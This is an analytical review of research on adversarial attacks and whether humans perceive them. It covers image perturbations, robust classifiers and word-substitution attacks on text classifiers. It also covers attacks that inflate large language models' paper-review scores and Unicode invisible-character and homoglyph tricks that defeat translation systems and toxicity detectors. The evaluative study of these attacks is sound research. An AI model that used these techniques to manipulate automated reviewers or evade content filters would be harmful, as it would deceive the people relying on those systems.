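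The estimate is rough because it comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the study. They also misnamed more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some photographs were probably hard to recognise at 32 pixels wide.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of its four raters named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%.

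The model's score was bound to rise, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the images it misclassified. They did not show people the 7,371 altered images that it classified correctly. Some of those may also have stopped looking like their original category, in which case the model was credited for answers that people would reject.

The study offers a second reason to expect a limit near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, then fitted curves to predict how robustness would grow with more computing power. The curves flatten at about 90%, close to the human estimate. This match is some evidence for the limit, but the curves extend far beyond anything the researchers could test. They calculated that reaching human performance this way would take 25,000 leading AI chips about 3,000 years.

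### When people change their answer and the model doesn't

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also too "invariant", meaning that their answers stay the same when relevant details change. They reported that one could alter what almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph shows without changing a network's internal activity.

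Making a classifier robust to small changes can also make it miss changes that people notice. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a simple digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, depending on whether its brightness is below or above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone adds dark grey strokes, with a brightness of 0.4, to turn a white 1 on a black background into a 4, a person sees a 4 with some faint strokes. The classifier turns the grey to black, so it processes the same image as before and answers "1". It would do very well in an ordinary robustness test, because no change smaller than 0.5 to a black or white pixel can affect its answer.

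Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same failure in leading robust models. They used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In one of their examples, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an overly robust model still classifies it as a 3.

A program made these images by taking a digit, such as an 8, and searching the training set for the most similar image of a different digit. It could rotate, shift, shear and resize the candidates to improve the match. In the published example, the best match was a 3. The program grouped the pixels that differed into clusters, then looked for the smallest set of clusters that would turn the 8 into a convincing 3. A simpler version instead limited how much any one pixel could change (the maximum norm)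 and moved every pixel towards the matching image as far as that limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same kinds of limit.

Forty people then labelled the digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an image as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

| Limit on the change (0 to 1 scale) | Who made the change | Images that people relabelled |
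|---|---|---|
| As few pixels as possible (26 on average when successful) | Program | 55% |
| Maximum norm 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Maximum norm 0.3 | Researcher | 26% |
| Maximum norm 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Maximum norm 0.4 | Researcher | 88% |

The 55% figure is doubtful. The text of the 2019 version gives 48 images out of 100, and the other outcomes it reports account for the remaining 52 (34 images kept their label and 18 had no consensus).

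Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a model by Zhang and colleagues (2019) that is mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly after any change with a maximum norm of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96 times. But people had relabelled 37 of the images, and the model's labels matched people's on only 63 of the 100. On the images altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof behind the guarantee is correct, but it covers changes large enough to alter the digit people see.

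On images that people had relabelled, a standard network agreed with the new labels more often than the robust models did. At a maximum norm of 0.4, it agreed 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the most robust models. The larger the changes a model was trained to withstand, the less it agreed with people. The size of the standard network's advantage is less certain, because at a norm of 0.3 the standard network in the 2020 paper agreed with people on 33% of the relabelled images, but the one in the 2019 version agreed on none.

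### Why no single limit works

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the use of one norm and one limit for every image. Every picture has a smallest change that would make people label it differently. If a model withstands only changes smaller than that, larger but harmless ones, such as a slight shift of the whole digit, may still fool it. If it withstands larger changes, it will keep the old label for some images that people would now label differently. A distance measure could avoid both errors only if images with the same label were always closer to each other than to images with different labels. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so designing one is as hard as solving the original classification problem.

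Ordinary test images rarely reveal excessive robustness. MNIST digits are centred, upright and mostly pure black and white, so few resemble the in-between images that the program made. A model can also score well using features that are stable but have little to do with a digit's identity. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good clue that it shows an 8, even when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.4. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the robust models agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the standard network.

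A maximum norm of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels, more than 25 times the 4-level limit that researchers use for ImageNet, so the digit results don't show that current ImageNet models are too robust within that limit. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear in photographs once models could withstand larger changes. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean norm of 19 (presumably on the 0 to 1 scale). The bird was still visible after they added random noise of the same norm instead. A model that kept the label "goldfinch" through every change of this size would mislabel the pineapple.

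### Images on which two models disagree

When a test alters a labelled photograph, the original label may no longer apply. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) proposed a test that avoids this problem. A program makes an image to which two models confidently give different labels, and people then say what they see. People can't agree with both models, so their answer counts against at least one of them, and the researchers don't have to decide in advance what the image shows.

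Golan and colleagues applied this method to MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. According to Reznik and colleagues, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model when the other model was a standard one. This is direct evidence that adversarial training brings a classifier's answers closer to people's, at least on small images. When both models were robust, however, the program often produced pictures in which people recognised nothing. Such pictures are a weaker test, because a classifier is trained to tell categories apart and isn't trained to recognise when a picture shows none of them.

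Reznik and colleagues wanted images that people could categorise. They used BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and searched for lists that would split two robust classifiers. For two categories, A and B, the program looked for an image X that solved this problem:

minimise −log P₁(A | X) − log P₂(B | X)

P₁ and P₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. The sum is small only if the first classifier gives a high probability to A and the second to B. The program tried 22 lists of numbers at a time and moved its search towards those that worked best, for up to 500 rounds. It could also adjust how strongly BigGAN drew on each of the two categories, so a picture could blend, say, a lion and a container ship.

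The eight categories were four animals and four vehicles. There were three images for each combination of the six classifier pairings and 56 ordered category pairs, or 1,008 images in total. After quality checks, 60 people from the United States each judged 168 images online, with no time limit, and ten people judged each image. Participants chose between the two models' labels without knowing where the labels came from.

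These images are synthetic, whereas adversarial perturbations are limited changes to real photographs. Adversarial training is only meant to keep a model's answers stable close to photographs, so it doesn't directly train the model where to put the boundary between "lion" and "container ship" for other images. Reznik and colleagues therefore accept that their results don't show a failure of robustness in the technical sense.

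### Why the four models scored 50%

On images designed to make the four models disagree, ResNet-101 matched people's choices 51.3% of the time, ConvNeXt-L 50.8%, Swin-L 49.3% and ViT-B 48.6%. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw an image matched a person's choice much more often, 85% to 87% of the time.

The experiment's design forces the four models' scores to average 50%, so the abstract's description of them as approximately at chance isn't strong evidence that the models are nothing like people. For every image, two models give opposite answers and the participant must pick one, so each human answer is a success for one model and a failure for the other. Each model took part in the same number of images, so the four scores have to average 50%, as they do.

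An individual model's score could still have been much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences followed one of the models, that model scored between 85% and 88%. If one model had scored 86% with real participants, the other three would have averaged 38%. The real result therefore shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the others, but it doesn't show how close they all are. Two models that matched people on 99% of images would also average 50% on images chosen from the few on which they disagreed.

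The same arithmetic limits two further analyses. Model scores stayed near 50% on images that all ten people had classified the same way, and on answers that people had marked "certain". The average has to be 50% in any subset of these images, so the scores alone can't support Reznik and colleagues' conclusion that the mismatch persists even when people are sure of what they see. The existence of such images does support it. Whenever all ten people agreed, one of the two robust models was wrong by their judgment, although the program had selected the image because that model favoured the other answer.

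A measure that also takes confidence into account doesn't have this built-in average. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15, both reliably above zero, while the other two models' scores did not differ reliably from zero. So the two convolutional models' responses still corresponded weakly with people's, even on images designed to make them disagree with another classifier.

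### Seventeen other models

A fairer comparison uses models that were not used to make or select the images. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. They also tested each of the original four classifiers on the images designed to make the other three disagree.

| Comparison | How often the two gave the same answer |
|---|---|
| One of the four original models and a person, on images made to split other models | 64.6–72.0% |
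| One of the 17 other models and a person | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| Two of the 17 models | 67.2% on average |
| Two people | 81.3% on average |

The study's most informative result is the gap between how often models agreed with people (67.3%) and how often people agreed with one another (81.3%). The design didn't predetermine either figure, and comparing individual models with individual people allows for disagreement among people. The models were a little over halfway from chance (50%) to the level of agreement between people, and even the best of the 17 reached only 73.2%. The models agreed with each other no more than they agreed with people, so they don't simply share one non-human way of sorting the pictures.

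The gap may still be larger on these images than it would be on others. The program searched for images on which robust classifiers disagreed, and many of the 17 models have designs similar to the four it used, but nobody searched for images on which people disagree. Reznik and colleagues suggest that each person may also have individual weaknesses, which remain hidden because researchers can't easily target one observer's vision. Wei and colleagues' experiments with personalised digits give some reason to take this possibility seriously, although the effects were small.

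Across the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's agreement with people and its size, its accuracy on clean photographs or its accuracy under attack. With only 17 models, the study could have missed a moderate relation. But the models' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 39% to 61%, so if robust accuracy were a good guide to how human-like a classifier is, there should have been some sign of it.

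The study had no standard models for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training had brought these classifiers closer to people. The earlier results on small images suggest that it had. So do the results of Gaziv and colleagues, whose perturbations worked on people only when robust models had produced them.

### Pictures that a network treats as equivalent

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, compared robust and standard networks by searching for the image changes to which each network is insensitive. They began with the image that most strongly activated a network's output for a category, such as "cup". They then used a program to search for pictures as different as possible from that image that still kept the output high. If people and the network are insensitive to the same changes, people should still be able to recognise the category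 in these pictures.

The program could measure the difference between pictures at several stages of the network. Measuring it in the raw pixels produced pictures that differed mainly in brightness and contrast, while measuring it at middle and late stages mostly changed texture and pose. The researchers showed the resulting pictures to other networks and to 25 people, who chose from 12 categories.

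The robust network's pictures were easier to recognise overall, which again suggests that adversarial training helps. But when the program varied the later stages, the robust network's pictures became much harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier, so the robust network's advantage shrank. The robust network had been trained to withstand pixel changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 3. Such training evidently makes a network ignore many of the pixel-level changes that people ignore, but does less to align it with people on larger changes such as a new pose.

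Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the pictures in each category look like, rather than only to tell the categories apart. Such classifiers might be more reliable on pictures very different from any training photograph. Golan and colleagues found that they predicted people's choices better than ordinary classifiers did on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, but no one has tested whether this holds for ImageNet's larger pictures and 1,000 categories.

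## Word substitutions and whether readers still take the same meaning

It is unfair to judge a classifier by an altered picture's original label if people would no longer give the picture that label. This happens even more easily with text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". When a program replaced "hardly" with "just", the classifier changed its answer from unfavourable to favourable, and some readers might have done the same.

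Word-substitution programs are meant to change a classifier's answer while preserving the text's meaning. Studies that tested the altered text on readers produced very different figures, largely because their questions differed.

### How a word-substitution attack works

Most of these programs need only the classifier's answers and its confidence in them, not access to its internal workings. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the usual procedure, which has four parts:

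1. The program ranks the words by their influence on the classifier, for example by deleting each one and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls.
2. For each influential word, it draws up a list of possible replacements.
3. It tries the replacements and rejects any that score too low on automatic measures of similarity to the original.
4. It works down the ranking, replacing one word after another, and stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes.

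TextFooler, an attack that appears in all the main studies of readers, finds replacements using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. The vectors it uses are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart. TextFooler considers the 50 nearest words and requires a similarity of at least 0.5, on a scale where perfect synonyms should score 1 and perfect opposites 0. It also represents the surrounding passage as a list of numbers, and requires a similarity of at least 0.878 between the passage before and after the change.

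In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that the passage filter compared each new version with the one just before it, so a text could drift far from the original in small steps. When they made the filter compare every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

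Morris and colleagues publish ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews, including this one:

| Version | Text | BERT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Broomfield uncovers a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue | Favourable (99.1%) |
| Altered by TextFooler | Broomfield uncovers a story pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots | Unfavourable (59.2%) |

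A reader could reasonably agree with BERT's classification here, since "pompous" is a criticism. TextFooler's other substitutions range from harmless to absurd. It changed a "passable date film" to a "presentable" one, and a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The replacements also tend to be rare words. In the news collection that Hauser and colleagues used, the median word that TextFooler removed had appeared 736 times in the classifier's training texts, and the median replacement only 18 times. The classifier was therefore trained on few examples of the new words, though an adult reader would know many of them.

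### What 378 readers made of altered reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine word-substitution attacks on 378 adults. They recruited 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through a paid online panel. The texts were reviews of at most 50 words, taken from two collections of film reviews and one of Yelp reviews.

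Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in mixed order, and never both versions of the same review. They labelled each text positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered texts, and afterwards compared those texts with the originals.

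Readers' labels matched the original label for 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones, so the substitutions account for a loss of about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class, but that figure includes disagreement that also occurs without substitutions, presumably because some reviews are ambiguous and some participants answered carelessly.

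The number of texts behind this loss depends on how the substitutions affected readers. If the substitutions reversed the sentiment of some texts and left the others intact, reversing about 22% would explain the loss. If they instead made some texts so confusing that readers guessed, about 44% would have to be that confusing, because half of the guesses would match the original label by chance. Confusion probably played some part, since readers rated the altered texts 2.60 out of 4 for clarity on average, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones.

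The nine attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Label matched the original | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 = no, 4 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
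| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

For the top four attacks, the label rates did not differ reliably from those for unaltered reviews. Each attack's rate is based on 88 to 233 answers, with a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, so the order within that group means little.

With BAE and CLARE, readers' labels matched the original little more often than guesses would. Both attacks choose replacements using a language model that predicts which words fit a given position. Hauser and colleagues point out that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit in "Today was a … day". This may also explain why readers were less suspicious of BAE and CLARE than of most other attacks, since the altered sentences read fairly naturally even though they no longer carried the original meaning.

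Overall, readers judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but also 21.43% of the unaltered ones. If both kinds of text count equally, they were right about 69% of the time. Morris and colleagues found almost the same accuracy, 69.2%, when people judged single sentences from film reviews, half of them altered by TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants at the start of the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some words, which probably made them more suspicious than people who come across a review online.

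Readers were also fairly good at finding the altered words. They identified 45% of the altered words in texts they already suspected, and 52% when the researchers told them how many to look for.

### More changed words, but no greater loss of the label

Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the texts by the share of words the attack had replaced, up to 40%. As this share grew, readers became more suspicious, found the texts less clear and thought less of the original meaning survived. But the researchers found no correlation between the share of replaced words and how often readers gave the original label.

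The missing correlation is less surprising given that the number of changes wasn't assigned at random. An attack stops when the classifier's answer changes. Some attacks end after one or two substitutions because they have replaced the word on which the judgement depends, as when "just" replaced "hardly". Others replace many words that matter less. The number of changes therefore partly reflects how hard the text was to attack, so the missing correlation doesn't show that adding more substitutions to a given text is harmless.

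The grammar results are harder to accept. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected texts without grammatical errors more often (73.0%) than texts with them (44.6%), and that readers reported fewer errors as more words changed. However, the questionnaire asked whether each text followed the rules of grammar, so the analysis may have counted "yes" as reporting an error. That would also explain why CLARE had the highest error rate of the nine attacks when readers saw the altered texts alone but the lowest when they compared them with the originals, and why BERT-Attack showed the reverse.

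### Asking readers about meaning

A sentiment label shows only whether a review is favourable. Morris and colleagues asked directly about meaning, using their five-point scale of agreement. Ten people judged each pair of texts, shown side by side with the differences highlighted.

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Texts from GeneticAttack, which repeatedly combines and modifies the most promising versions of a text, averaged 2.70. Both averages were below the pass mark of 4 ("agree"). On average, only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer for a text.

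For each of four attacks, Hauser and colleagues took 100 word substitutions, showed each one separately in a fragment of about 11 words, and asked five people whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree" and 6 meant "agree".

| Attack | Source of replacements | Average rating | Rated above 5 | Rated above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
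| TextFooler | Word vectors | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | Lists of synonyms | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | Language model | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

The developers of these attacks had reported much better results. Hauser and colleagues blame how researchers present the texts. People who compare two long documents that differ by a few words may call them similar without examining the differences. Showing only the changed fragment prevents this, but it also removes context that might have made an odd word understandable.

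PWWS scored badly even though it uses real synonyms. It takes them from WordNet, a database that lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but it does not check which sense the text uses. In Chiang and Lee's example, "I highly recommend it", "commend" would be an acceptable replacement for "recommend". PWWS could also substitute "urge", which is a synonym only in sentences such as "The travel agent recommends not to travel".

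Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 PWWS substitutions in 4,140 altered news items. Only 20.2% used a synonym for the sense the word had in the text, while 75.4% used a synonym for another sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. No readers took part in this study. The researchers used software to identify each word's sense, and errors in that step could have made the results look worse.

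However, the ratings Hauser and colleagues collected support the diagnosis. PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler (3.83 against 3.88) when people saw only the original word and its replacement. Its average fell to 2.70 when they saw the words in context, as one would expect if the replacements were synonyms of the wrong sense.

### Why the filters let bad substitutions through

Chiang and Lee found that the automatic filters meant to reject such replacements often can't. Word vectors were very good at separating synonyms from opposites, but only slightly better than chance at separating synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for the wrong sense. Replacing words with their opposites reduced the passage filter's similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms, because the rest of the passage stayed the same.

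Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum similarity for whole texts at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings of how well the meaning was preserved rose to 3.94–4.18 on three collections of reviews, while the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

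According to Chiang and Lee, even the stricter version of the attack often just puts a verb into the wrong form, which barely affects the similarity scores. The grammar checker is meant to catch such errors, but when Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors into each of 1,039 correct news items, it reported only about one error per item. The attack therefore exploits a weakness in the checker as well as in the classifier. A reader would notice the bad grammar but would usually still understand the text.

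### From single substitutions to whole attacks

Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning. They did not ask anyone to judge a complete altered text. Instead, they counted an attack as valid only if readers would accept every substitution in it, and calculated the share of valid attacks from the ratings of single substitutions:

P(valid) ≈ Σ_i p(i) × q^i

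Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of substitutions that readers accept. For TextFooler, q is 0.24 with a cut-off of "somewhat agree". The chance that an attack is valid is then 24% with one substitution, 5.8% with two (0.24²), and 1.4% with three (0.24³).

The overall estimate of 4% is higher than 1.4% because some attacks change only one or two words. In a related set of TextFooler attacks, 26% of those on Yelp reviews and 11% of those on news items did so. Attacks with three or more substitutions can add little more than one percentage point, so most of the 4% must come from attacks with one or two.

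The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the estimate is probably too generous. They assume that several changes together disturb the meaning more than each would alone, even when each is acceptable. They also note that most of the attacks choose the most similar text for the final substitution, so the last change tends to be milder than the others.

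The estimate may also be too low, because some texts probably offer good synonyms for most of their important words, while others offer hardly any. Suppose readers would accept 44% of the substitutions in half of the texts and 4% in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the chance that readers would accept all three substitutions in the same text rises from 1.4% to 4.3%. If each text had only acceptable substitutions or only unacceptable ones, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

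The value of q is uncertain too. With only 100 substitutions, a result of 24% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 33%, which would put the chance for three substitutions between 0.4% and 3.6%. If the researchers drew the 100 at random from all of TextFooler's substitutions, most came from attacks that changed many words. But the estimate depends mainly on attacks that changed one or two words, where the acceptance rate might be different.

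A stricter cut-off of "agree" halves q to 12% and reduces the chance that three substitutions all pass to 0.2%. But requiring every substitution to pass affects the result more than the cut-off does. TextFooler changes about nine words in a typical news item. Even if readers accepted 80% of its substitutions, all nine would pass only 13% of the time. Under this rule, nearly any attack that changes many words will count as invalid, including some that produce texts a reader would accept as a whole.

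The 4% is therefore a rough estimate under a demanding definition. The ratings from Morris and colleagues suggest that readers are more forgiving of whole texts. TextFooler averaged 3.28 out of 5, which would be surprising if only 4% of its texts were acceptable, unless nearly all the others scored close to the middle of the scale. This comparison is also rough, because the two studies used partly different texts. Still, both found that TextFooler often fails to preserve meaning, and the low acceptance rate for single substitutions doesn't depend on the formula.

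### Why a label can survive when the meaning doesn't

Readers usually gave reviews altered by TextFooler their original label, but hardly any of its attacks counted as preserving meaning, so the results seem to contradict each other.

| Study | What the result measures | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether readers gave a review its original label | 85.9% (88.8% for unaltered reviews) |
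| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the altered review preserved the meaning, from 1 to 4 | 2.47 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes to a whole text preserved the meaning, from 1 to 5 | 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether a single substitution preserved the meaning | 24% rated above "somewhat agree" |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether every substitution in an attack would pass (calculated) | About 4% |

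A word substitution can make nonsense of a detail in a review without changing its overall judgement, as an example from Morris and colleagues shows. The original review praised a film's "clever bits" but called it "only partly satisfying". TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", and BERT's classification changed from unfavourable to favourable. A reader can still tell that the reviewer had reservations, because "only partly satisfying" is untouched. Under the rule that Hauser and colleagues used, though, one such substitution makes the attack invalid.

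Reviews often express the same opinion several times, so readers who miss one clue can still recover the label from the others. With only two labels, a reader who understands nothing will also be right about half the time. A rough understanding counts for much less when the question is about meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that reviews altered by TextFooler kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones, but their average rating for preserved meaning was only about midway between "somehow" (2) and "almost" (3).

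Differences in the texts may explain some of the remaining gap. Hauser and colleagues used news items as well as Yelp reviews, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used only reviews. A news item's topic may still be clear after many substitutions, but what it reports depends on names, actions and other details.

The appropriate measure depends on the text's purpose. Someone who wants a hostile review to slip past a filter may need only the hostility to survive. Someone spreading a false news story needs readers to take away a particular claim. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an attack on a fake-news detector that replaced names with invented ones such as "Donald Hobo". The detector no longer classified the story as fake, but the story had also become much less believable.

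### Harmless substitutions that still change a classifier's answer

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is far more robust than the attacks suggest. The low success rate of the stricter TextFooler supports this conclusion for attacks that must start from a given set of texts. But *Double Perturbation* shows that a small change to those texts can expose many more weaknesses.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) changed a few words in a sentence from a film review to make a similar, natural-sounding sentence, which did not need to keep the original meaning. They then replaced one word in the new sentence with a listed synonym, such as "film" with "movie", and checked whether the classifier classified the two versions differently. For 98.7% of the original sentences, they found a nearby pair that BERT classified differently, after changing an average of 1.4 words to make the new sentence.

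For 100 successful attacks, the researchers had three people label the sentiment of each sentence before and after the synonym substitution, and used the median. The label stayed the same for 71% of the constructed sentences. It stayed the same for only 85% of the original sentences given the same substitution, so some of the changes were probably noise or poor synonyms. One listed pair was "bad" and "unhealthy", which are not interchangeable in a description of a school play.

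In about seven out of ten cases, the substitution changed the classifier's answer but not the readers'. This is better evidence that people and classifiers differ than a high success rate for TextFooler, because only one word changed and readers confirmed that the label still applied. The two conclusions about BERT can both be true. BERT resists most meaning-preserving attacks on the sentences in a test set, but almost every one of those sentences has a close variant in which swapping one word for a synonym changes BERT's answer.

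### Attacks on language models that review papers

Researchers have since tried the same attacks on large language models, which can judge long documents and explain their judgements. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, as reviewers of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models scored each paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and soundness, and the attacks were meant to raise the total score.

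A full paper is too long for a program to test every word, so Lin and colleagues first had the model review the unaltered paper and looked for wording that the review shared with it. They then altered those passages, assuming the model had focused on them. Besides TextFooler and BERT-Attack, they tried inserting typos or punctuation marks and rewriting sentences in another style.

An attack counted as successful if the total rose by at least one point out of 80. By this measure, TextFooler succeeded on 85% to 92% of the papers in the main collection, depending on the model. The total rose by an average of 3.0 to 4.7 points, or about half a point per aspect.

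Some of this increase may be due to chance, because the researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, so the language model can give the same paper slightly different scores. TextFooler queried the model about 50 times per paper and looked for the highest total, which could have risen by a point or more even if the substitutions had no effect. A fair comparison would score the unaltered paper equally often and take the highest of those totals.

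The examples also raise doubts about whether the attacks preserve meaning. In a sentence about a model that can help with "implicit relation discovery", BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit", which reverses a technical claim. TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon" in the same sentence, which is odd but leaves the claim recognisable. Lin and colleagues describe such edits as faithful to the original meaning because the altered sentences scored above 0.98 on an automatic measure of similarity. Chiang and Lee had already shown that such scores may fall only slightly when a word is replaced with its opposite.

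Lin and colleagues also asked 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field to identify the attacked papers and find the altered paragraphs. The researchers conclude that the alterations can escape human notice. This fits with the earlier studies, even though readers there detected well over half of the altered texts. Those texts were a few dozen words long at most and often had many substitutions, whereas a reader of a full paper has to find a few altered passages among thousands of words.

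The students' task measured detection, which is a poor guide to whether readers still take the same meaning. "Paragon" might make a reader suspicious without causing misunderstanding. "Explicit" looks normal in a technical paper, so a reader could easily miss the substitution and misunderstand what the method does.

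## Look-alike and invisible characters

Word substitutions often change a text's meaning, but an attack on the text's encoding keeps the words and changes the numerical codes a computer uses to store them. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested such changes on translation programs, toxicity detectors and other language systems. They also put 1,000 invisible characters in the paper's title as a demonstration.

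### One visible word, many encodings

Unicode, the usual standard for storing text, gives every character a number. It covered 143,859 characters when Boucher and colleagues wrote. A font then supplies a shape for each number, and the reader sees only the shapes. The same visible word can come from many different sequences of numbers, and Boucher and colleagues describe four ways to produce them:

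| Change | What the computer stores | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | An extra code that has no shape | The original text |
| Homoglyph | A different character with the same or nearly the same shape | The same or nearly the same text |
| Reordering | Characters in another order, with codes that rearrange them for display | The original text |
| Deletion | Extra characters, with codes that erase them from the display | The original text |

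These Unicode features have legitimate uses. For example, an Arabic newspaper article that quotes an English phrase needs codes that control text direction.

A language model receives the characters' stored codes rather than their shapes. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or common parts of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. If a character isn't in the tokenizer's vocabulary, the tokenizer may replace it with a generic "unknown" token. An invisible character can also split a word in two.

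Boucher and colleagues added two invisible characters to the sentence "And I think about my father", one of them between "fat" and "her". A Facebook model then translated it into French as a sentence about "ma masse adipeuse", meaning "my body fat". The model had apparently processed "fat" as a separate word, while anyone looking at the English would still have read "father".

### The loss from one to five changes

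Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems, three of them commercial, on five tasks. They had no access to the systems' internal workings. A search program tried different changes and kept those that did the most damage, with a limit of five changes per text.

They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. For the sentence about the father, the score fell as follows:

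| Invisible characters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU score | 100 | 19.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

One short sentence can exaggerate the effect, because a few wrong words change its score a lot. But the average score over 500 sentences also fell as the number of changes grew.

The other tasks involved labelling text. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity detector by up to 75%. In one example, the toxicity rating for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. With five changes, the attack could make a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another give a chosen answer up to 80% of the time, compared with about 33% for unaltered text. For a model that names the emotion in a sentence, the rate was up to 79.2%. With six possible emotions, the rate for unaltered text would be about 17%.

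The attacks had their highest success rate, 90.2%, against a model that finds names of people and places. This rate is harder to interpret because the researchers counted an attack as successful if even one token received the chosen label. Invisible characters had no effect on this model, the emotion model or IBM's detector. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers ignored these characters or that the models' training data included them.

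### Identical rendering in place of a test on readers

Boucher and colleagues call a change imperceptible if the text looks exactly the same on screen or the difference is too subtle for an average reader to notice in common fonts. They inferred imperceptibility from how software displays the characters and report no test on readers. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the usual reason for skipping human tests, which is that they are slow and expensive. It also calls a norm a good substitute for human judgment of images, although Borji's results suggest otherwise.

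Identical rendering is a much better substitute for testing human readers than a norm is. If two texts produce the same pixels, nobody can tell them apart by looking, so a test would add little. This applies to invisible characters, reorderings and deletions wherever the software displays them as intended.

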